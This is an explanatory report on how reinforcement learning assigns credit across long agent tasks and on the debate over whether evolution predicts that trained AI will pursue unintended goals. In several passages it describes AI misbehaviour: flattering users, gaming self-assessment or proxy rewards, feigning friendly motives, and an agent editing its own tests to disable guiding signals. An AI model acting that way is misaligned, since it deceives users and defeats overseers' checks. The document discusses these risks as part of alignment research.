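Researchers mostly add signals for individual steps, because a single result at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks, found this pattern in both training and testing.

Meta's *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) creates these signals without an outside judge. In the paper, models learn to answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. For one question, the model has to find the date of death of "Catherine, of the birthplace of Franco Silva". It has to find out that Silva was born in Genoa and then look up Catherine of Genoa, who died on 15 September 1510. An attempt that looks up Silva's death instead will get the wrong date.

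The method adds three steps to GRPO:

1. When the text of an attempt reaches 16,384 tokens, the model writes a summary, which replaces the earlier text so that the model can continue. At the end of the summary, it lists the few turns that mattered most, usually two to five. It does this again after its final answer, so that the last turns can get credit too. If it leaves out the list, the whole attempt gets a reward of 0.
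2. The program compares the listed, or cited, turns across 16 attempts at the same question. Two searches match if they found mostly the same documents, and two page openings match if they opened the same document.
3. The program multiplies GRPO's adjustment by a weight that depends on which attempts cited the turn.

The last column of the table applies these weights to the earlier example, in which 4 of 16 attempts pass.

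| Which attempts cited the turn | Weight | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| At least two passing, none failing | 2.5 | +4.33 |
| One passing, none failing | 1.5 | +2.60 |
| Some passing and some failing | 1 | +1.73 or −0.58 |
| One failing, none passing | 1 | −0.58 |
| At least two failing, none passing | 1.5, falling to 1 during training | −0.87 at first |
| None | 1 | +1.73 or −0.58 |

A useless turn in a passing attempt still becomes more likely, but by less than the turns that seem to have led to the answer. Comparing turns with each other prevents a model from getting extra credit for all of them by citing every one.

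Yin and colleagues trained on 747 questions from the BrowseComp-Plus test and kept 83 for the final evaluation. They used two sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The table gives the percentage of the 83 questions that each version answered correctly.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
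|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Best rival method | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |
| Self-Credit with randomly chosen citations | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| Self-Credit without the penalty for repeated failures | 26.5 | 34.9 |

Models trained with Self-Credit scored 37.0 and 36.2 percentage points higher than the untrained models, and 8.5 and 5.6 points higher than the best alternatives. The lead over the alternatives was about seven and five questions out of 83, averaged over three runs. GRPO alone produced nearly two-thirds of the gain over the untrained models, even though it gave every token in an attempt the same credit. On two other tests of open-web research, a smaller model trained with Self-Credit beat the best alternative by 4.9 and 4.7 points.

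The penalty for repeated failures was essential. Without it, the smaller model searched too much and did not learn to settle on an answer, probably because cited turns earned extra credit. The simulated learner with too strong an aversion to thirst made a similar mistake.

Self-Credit gets no more information from each result than GRPO does. The extra help comes from the model's own judgement of which turns mattered, checked against other attempts. When Yin and colleagues compared the cited turns with those that a stronger model considered important, the larger model's citations scored 71.7 out of 100, while random citations scored 44.7. The model can rule out most possible causes before it uses the result, much as a mouse does when it blames its illness on a new flavour.

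The method treats each turn's contribution as independent, although a model can open a document only after a search has found it. It also needs a rule for deciding when two turns match, and that rule is easier to write for searches than for many other kinds of work.

The run had 115 steps of 256 attempts each, a total of 29,440 attempts, or about 39 per training question. The pass-or-fail results would all fit in less than four kilobytes, roughly a page and a half of plain text. That is far too little information to teach a network with 8 billion parameters how to read or search, so the results must mostly have strengthened abilities the model already had from pre-training.

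### Other ways to divide the credit

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses hindsight instead of citations. After an attempt succeeds, the program adds the successful outcome to the model's input and calculates the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. If three actions score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, dividing each score by their average of 0.6 gives ratios of 1.5, 0.5 and 1. Actions with higher ratios get more extra credit on top of GRPO's adjustment. In a successful attempt, a low ratio does not reduce an action's ordinary credit.

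Tan and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, HCAPO succeeded 91.4% of the time and GRPO 77.6%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, HCAPO succeeded 73.8% of the time and GRPO 66.1%, and successful training also shortened the average attempt from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. HCAPO barely beat GiGPO, an earlier method that compares different actions taken in the same situation, which scored 90.8% in ALFWorld and 72.8% in WebShop.

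The hindsight calculation took only 8.3% of the training time because the model does not have to generate any new text. The calculation relies on the model to recognise which actions mattered, and Tan and colleagues note that small models may do this poorly. Self-Credit relies on the model's judgement too, but it can correct a citation when the same turn also appears in failed attempts.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, went back to something like a value function, which they calculate from the attempts themselves. Their program combines all the attempts at a task into one map and estimates the chance of success from each situation on it. Suppose eight attempts start in a hallway. Four go to the kitchen, where three succeed, and four go to the bedroom, where one succeeds. Leaving aside a small discount for longer routes, the chance of success is ½ in the hallway, ¾ in the kitchen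 and ¼ in the bedroom. The credit for a move is

log(chance after the move) − log(chance before the move)

Going to the kitchen earns 0.41 and going to the bedroom earns −0.69. The attempt that went to the kitchen and failed still gets credit for going there, which it would not get under GRPO. This credit has the same form as the harmless kind of reward shaping, with the logarithm of the chance of success as the potential. In ALFWorld, the method's success rate was up to 24.6 points higher than GRPO's. But the method needs the same situations to recur across attempts, and its mathematics assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation.

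Credit for the overall result remains useful even when a model also receives credit for single steps. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model succeeded in 85.9% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with credit for whole attempts only, and in 84.6% with credit for single steps only. An equal mixture reached 93.1%. Giving more weight to step credit where the model's response was more surprising raised this to 96.9%.

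An agent can also create something like a proximal reward for itself. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), the model writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. The program turns a positive assessment into a reward of 0.1 and a negative one into −0.1, and adds the total to the reward for the final result. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 86.7% to 96.9%.

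Ten positive assessments earn as much reward as completing the task, so a model could score well by praising itself. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the self-assessment rewards no weight for the first 40 steps of training, raised the weight to full by step 50, and reduced it to zero between steps 70 and 80, so that only the real result counted by the end. Evolution has no equivalent of that last stage, because a forager has no usable final result to switch to.

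### Scoring the whole model

Evolution strategies avoid the problem of dividing credit among actions altogether. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to language models with billions of parameters. In each round, their program makes 30 copies of the model and adds a small random change to every parameter of each copy. Each copy works on the tasks and gets a score. The program then moves the original model towards the changes in copies that scored well and away from the changes in copies that scored badly:

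*θ* ← *θ* + *α* × (*R*₁*ε*₁ + *R*₂*ε*₂ + … + *R*₃₀*ε*₃₀) ÷ 30

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *ε*ₙ for the random changes in copy *n*, *R*ₙ for that copy's score relative to the others, and *α* for the learning rate. The update raises a parameter if it went up in the copies that scored well and down in those that scored badly.

Each copy always writes its most probable next token, so the copies' outputs differ only because of the changes to their parameters, and longer attempts add no randomness. Earlier researchers used 10,000 or more copies for much smaller networks, and Qiu and colleagues do not know why 30 are enough. They suggest that only a few directions of change may matter in a pre-trained model.

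Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the best reinforcement learning result from several methods, including GRPO. They tuned the settings of these methods separately for each model, but used the same evolution strategy settings throughout.

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
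|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

On mathematics problems, the evolution strategy did about as well as strong reinforcement learning methods. These tasks require a single written answer, so the experiments do not show how well it would train an agent that takes dozens of turns.

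Natural selection has no equivalent of the averaging step. The program combines the results from all 30 copies into one model and starts the next round from that model, whereas a mother with a useful variant cannot pass it on to the rest of her generation.

### A life and a training run

A model gets less information from a single attempt than the forager could get from a lifetime, since a pass or a fail provides at most one bit and a final number of surviving children provides about 2.5. But training has the advantage of repetition. If a new policy raised a model's chance of passing from 50% to 55%, detecting the improvement reliably would take about 1,570 attempts with each policy, by the formula used earlier for groups of women. The Self-Credit run made 1,570 attempts in just over six of its 115 steps.

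| | A forager's life | Self-Credit's training run | AlphaZero learning chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One life, with about six births | 29,440 | 44 million games |
| Delay before the result | About 20 years for each child to grow up | One attempt, of at most 100 turns | One game |
| Resets | None | Every attempt starts again from the question | Every game starts from the same position |
| Parallel copies | None | 16 attempts at each question, 256 in each step | Games on about 5,000 chips |
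| Information per attempt | About 2.5 bits | At most 1 bit | At most 1.6 bits |
| Luck | Fevers, droughts and accidents | Random choices by the model, with the same documents every time | Random choices in play, with no chance in the rules |
| Known at the start | Inherited rewards, responses and readiness to learn | Whatever the model learned in pre-training | The rules of chess |
| Whether learning carries over | Only through teaching and copying | Yes, into every later attempt | Yes, into every later game |

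AlphaZero, which started with almost no knowledge, needed tens of millions of games. The language model started with a great deal of knowledge and needed fewer than 30,000 attempts. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the forager is worse off than either system, with little initial knowledge and only one attempt.

The training runs also depend on tasks that developers can score as soon as an attempt ends. If the real result takes months or years, the developer faces much the same delay as the forager.

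## What does the comparison show about the goals of trained AI?

The delay in reproductive outcomes matters for more than learning efficiency, because some writers use evolution to predict what AI systems will want. Natural selection favoured genes that raised fitness, yet it produced people who want food, sex, friendship and art, and who use contraception. These writers argue that training an AI on an objective may likewise produce an AI that wants something else.

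Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, made this argument in an essay that Jacob Cannell quotes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Soares wrote that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they could not reason about fitness. Their descendants could, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar to happen with AI. In what he calls the sharp left turn, a system's abilities would suddenly improve across many fields, but the good behaviour it had learned in training would not carry over.

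Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book appeared in September 2025 and argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the example of a squirrel that hoards nuts without knowing about winter. To hoard nuts for the sake of leaving descendants, a squirrel would need to understand winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could do that. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers in an AI's network to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it, likewise, to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour, whether or not the developers would have chosen it.

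### Three versions of the objection

Much of this debate takes place on the online forum LessWrong, where several writers have objected that evolution never gave people the learning signal that developers can give an AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) states this objection most strongly. A brain learns from its rewards and from errors in its predictions, and none of these signals measures fitness. Pope estimates conservatively that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while selection changes the genes only once in that time. Selection also does not correct someone while she is learning habits that lower her fitness.

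To repeat evolution's result, a developer would therefore have to build a learner whose rewards left out the developer's aims, let it do billions of times more learning than the outer loop, and never supervise it. Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other car makers have nothing to learn from its accidents.

Pope also objects to the usual story about condoms, in which evolution trained people in one environment and then deployed them in another. Each brain starts learning at birth, so a modern adult is the product of a new training run in a world that already contains condoms. This is correct about what people learn, but modern people inherited their pleasures from ancestors who had no reliable contraception. In AI terms, people are trained on new data with an old reward, and a developer could create the same mismatch by reusing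 a reward that had worked well on earlier tasks.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also rejects the comparison with evolution but is less reassured. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a human lifetime to a training run, and an adult mind to the trained system. Engineers thus do evolution's job, including writing the rewards. Byrnes expects them to start with "whatever is easy and obvious" and then proceed by trial and error. He thinks the resulting goals pose very difficult problems, and he does not know whether this route is safer than an automated search like evolution.

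According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, Byrnes later replaced evolution in the comparison with an imaginary designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then stays away for 100,000 years. Even if she chose every reward carefully, she might be surprised by what people came to want while she was away. Ev corresponds to a developer who chooses an AI's rewards well and then lets it act and learn for a long time without correction.

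Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to a dispute described earlier in this report. Answering the forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning process, whereas Cosmides and Tooby give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Cosmides and Tooby. If adult desires are largely inborn, selection shaped them fairly directly and still did not produce a desire for fitness. The lack of a learning signal from reproductive outcomes matters more if people learn most of their desires from rewards.

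Cannell denies that evolution failed, so his objection does not depend on the missing signal. He estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape, measured by copies of their genes. A real failure would have left traces of intelligent species that lost interest in reproducing and died out, and nobody has found any. Cannell agrees that most people do not pursue fitness deliberately, but he thinks only the result matters.

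One commenter replied that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not the total number of copies. Suppose a variant gives its bearers 2% more children than others, but lowers everyone's number of children by 3% once the whole population carries it. The variant spreads, and people end up with about 1% fewer children than before. Population size is therefore an uncertain measure of what selection favoured. Cannell's argument also leaves out goals. A population can grow while its members want something other than growth, and developers may care what an AI wants because they do not know what it will do when conditions change.

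### How much should the human case count?

People cannot learn from their reproductive outcomes within one lifetime, and this changes how much we can infer about trained AI from the human case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training usually produces the intended goal. The table uses invented numbers to show how much her estimate should change when she learns that people do not mainly want reproductive fitness.

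| Could people have learned from fitness? | Chance of this result if training usually works | Chance of this result if training usually fails | Her new estimate that training usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| No | 95% | 99% | 51% |

If people could never have learned from reproductive fitness, they would lack it as a goal whether or not training usually works, so their case is almost no evidence about training.

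*The Evolution Argument Sucks* reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of genes. Selection acts on a genome, which would have to make every adult want an abstract goal, whatever environment they grew up in. The essay calls this impossible. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to choose only a network's design and training settings and hope that the right goal emerged, but developers adjust the network itself.

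The essay accepts a weaker conclusion, that selecting things by some criterion can produce things whose goal is not to meet that criterion. People are an example, and one example is enough to establish this. But it does not show how often this happens or how far the goals will differ from the criterion.

### Is fitness really so distant?

Some defenders of the analogy reply that fitness is not so remote a signal. A person's grandchildren can be counted after about fifty years, and a large training run takes several months, so the delays differ by a factor of about a hundred. AI systems also read and write much faster than people, so a system may do as much thinking in a training run as a person does in a lifetime.

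The reply is a sound answer to an argument that relies only on delay. But a woman's reproductive outcomes are also few and noisy, whereas a developer can repeat a short task hundreds of times.

Grandchildren also arrive soon enough for a person to want and plan for them, even if she cannot learn from how many she has. If evolution could feasibly have made that desire stronger, the 95% in the table is too high. Replacing it with 70%, and the 99% with 95%, changes the estimated probability that training usually fails to 58%, which makes the human case slightly stronger evidence.

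### Does rewarding a result make it the goal?

Pope's objection shows that developers have an opportunity evolution lacked, but not that they will use it successfully. Training makes a system more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. Two systems that behave alike earn the same rewards, even if one aims at the rewarded result and the other at something that has always accompanied it.

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions. On 950 of them, the user likes the accurate answer best, and on the other 50 the user prefers a flattering mistake. The table compares an assistant that aims to be accurate with one that aims to please, assuming each always achieves its aim.

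| What earns a point | Assistant that aims at accuracy | Assistant that aims to please |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, on all 1,000 questions | 1,000 | 950 |
| Accuracy, on only the 950 where the two aims agree | 950 | 950 |
| The user's approval, on all 1,000 questions | 950 | 1,000 |

A reward for accuracy favours the right assistant if the training includes the 50 awkward questions. Without those questions, the reward is still correct, but both assistants earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on which aim the network learns more easily. A reward for approval favours the wrong assistant.

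Yudkowsky and Soares say that today's training data do not distinguish being helpful from getting people to say the AI is helpful. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* they report that models have learned to flatter users, sometimes to the point of inducing psychosis, and compare this with the squirrel's urge to hoard. They cite no experiment there. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, accepts that models sometimes validate users' delusions, but attributes this to the training objective, since developers also want users to enjoy the assistant's company.

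The reply's explanation fits the best-known case. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The system learned what the new reward favoured. The episode shows that a poor reward produces poor behaviour, but not that the model would still have flattered users if the reward had been correct.

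Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim is that rewards can be correct on every training example and still not determine which goal an AI learns. Developers can reduce this problem by adding examples in which the possible goals would lead to different behavior, but only if they think of them. Condoms let people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing, but for most of human evolution no reliable ones existed for selection to act on. A more capable AI will encounter and create more situations that its developers did not think to include in training.

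Optimists point out that training often works. One of the two invented characters in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* says that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time. This is good evidence about situations that resemble the training, but it doesn't show whether a system aims at accuracy or aims to please, because both kinds of system do well in those situations.

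The reply about selective breeding proposes dogs as a better comparison than wild animals. Breeders, like AI developers, choose the environment and decide which behaviour to encourage, and most dogs are friendly to people. A breeder can also observe a dog's behaviour directly, without waiting for it to have grandchildren. But the same essay describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with owners who play with them more. Breeding dogs to behave well around actual owners does not show what they would do if they could design their owners.

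### Does finer control help?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent shapes a mind in more detail than selection does. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also part of the supplement, they note that the results of selection had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Their example, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

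They think a network's extra capacity could make honest motives less likely. Our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good friends, and the simplest way for a few genes to achieve this was to produce people who really were good friends. A network can store so many conversational patterns that it can talk like a friend without having a friend's motives.

The essay on selective breeding draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. A network with that much capacity can learn a detailed concept of human welfare, which no genome could contain, and further training can link the concept to what the model does. The essay's evidence is that developers have trained models to recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and to guide the user gently back towards reality. This shows that the concept affects behaviour in familiar cases. Neither side describes an experiment that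 distinguishes a model that cares about welfare from one that has learned to talk as if it does.

### What happens when a model learns within a task?

Pope's contrast is clearest when training has only one level. Training can also produce a system that itself learns, which recreates something like the two loops. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, describes a simple case in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. A network with a memory moves through a T-shaped maze with a reward in the left or right arm, which occasionally switches sides. Training over many mazes teaches the network to count recent failures and change direction after several. It can then find the reward in a new maze without changing its parameters.

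A language model does something similar on a long task when it reads an error message and changes its plan. Pope suggests looking for a part of a system that updates about a billion times as often as the outer process. Even if one attempt at a long software task takes a million tokens, as Ord guesses, that is less than a thousandth of Pope's figure for a human lifetime. The comparison is rough because a token is not equivalent to an adjustment to a brain.

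The outer loop also has more access to the inner one than evolution had. GRPO adjusts the probability of every token the model wrote, including its reasoning, whereas selection cannot adjust the forager's individual thoughts.

This advantage lasts only while training continues. Byrnes expects that future systems will need to learn constantly, using what they learn in the first five minutes of a problem to work on it for the next five. If such a system works alone for a year, most of what it knows about its job may come from learning that no developer has scored. Its developers would then be in Ev's position, although they could return much sooner than she did.

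### Tasks whose results take years

In other tasks, the developer has no usable final result even during training. Branwen gives the example of running a company when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions over many years and gets one bit of information about all of them. If the company fails, the cause might be the accountant, the research budget, the city, a new regulation or a war.

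An AI trained to run companies would face the same problem if its only reward were the company's survival. If a better policy raised the share of companies that stay solvent for five years from 50% to 55%, a reliable test would need 1,570 attempts with each policy, as in the earlier example, and each attempt would last five years. A developer could use simulated companies, but the AI would then learn to succeed in the simulation, which stands in for the real economy.

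Branwen suggests that many systems cope with such delays as evolution does, by using two loops. The inner loop learns from frequent signals that may mislead, and the outer loop uses a result that is hard to fake, such as death or bankruptcy. For example, a company judges its staff by measures such as the number of daily users, and the market eventually tests whether those measures led to profit.

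DeepMind researchers used this arrangement in 2018 to train a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. Learning only from wins and losses would have been very slow, so each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. An agent that valued these events wrongly could earn a lot of internal reward and still lose. After each set of matches, the program replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones and made changes to the copies, including to their internal rewards. Internal rewards that did not help agents win therefore disappeared from the population.

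The arrangement worked because a match is short. With companies that take five years to succeed or fail, each round of replacement would take five years, a slow pace like that faced by mothers on Yasawa Island or a band of foragers.

Branwen's comparison of farming with traditional medicine shows how much the quality of feedback matters. Farmers see a harvest every year, and the link between cause and effect is fairly direct, so traditional farming often works reasonably well. A healer cannot easily tell what helped, because patients often recover by themselves and those who seek treatment differ from those who do not. Branwen concludes that hardly any traditional medicine works apart from simple treatments such as setting bones. He is more sceptical about inherited customs than the Henrichs, whose example is fish taboos concerning a poison that usually makes people ill within a day.

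In these terms, writing a program that must pass a set of tests is like farming, while choosing a research direction is closer to medicine. A good direction may look like a failure for years, while a bad one may produce many papers. The table lists some stand-ins a trainer could use for a late result, and ways a system could score well on them without achieving that result.

| Task | Real result | Earlier stand-in | How a system could exploit the stand-in |
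|---|---|---|---|
| Running a company | Profit over many years | Number of daily users | Sell below cost |
| Choosing a research direction | Discoveries that hold up | Reviewers' ratings of the proposal | Propose whatever reviewers already like |
| Advising someone in distress | The person's life improves | The user's approval | Flatter the user |
| Feeding oneself, for a person | Surviving descendants | Sweetness | Drink sugary drinks |

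Trainers already use stand-in rewards on tasks that last only minutes. Self-Credit gives extra credit for cited steps, and Wang and colleagues reward a model's own assessments. Without a penalty for repeated failures, Self-Credit's extra credit led the smaller model to search too much. Both groups of researchers could keep the stand-in in check because every attempt also had a real result. A trainer who will not know the right answer for five years cannot check a stand-in this way in the meantime.

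A stand-in is also weaker if the learner can switch it off. Branwen describes the surgeon Paul Brand's attempts to make artificial pain for people with leprosy or diabetes who could no longer feel injuries. Sensors in gloves and socks warned the wearers of heat or pressure, but the wearers ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, some patients turned the device off, did the dangerous task and turned it on again. Branwen argues that natural pain protects the body because people cannot dismiss it so easily. An AI agent that could edit its own tests or records could similarly disable the signals meant to guide it.

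Trainers still have advantages over evolution when results come late. They can think ahead about how a proxy reward might fail, read what the system wrote, and replace a bad reward within weeks of noticing the problem. Selection could correct a misplaced taste only through the early deaths or smaller families of those who had it.

But selection tested its stand-ins, such as the taste for sweetness, against reproductive success in every generation. A developer may not have time to test stand-ins against real results. Suppose a developer uses reviewers' ratings to train a model to choose research directions, then uses that model to help build a successor six months later. Nobody will yet know whether the directions it chose were any good, so the ratings will have shaped two generations of models before the first real result arrives.
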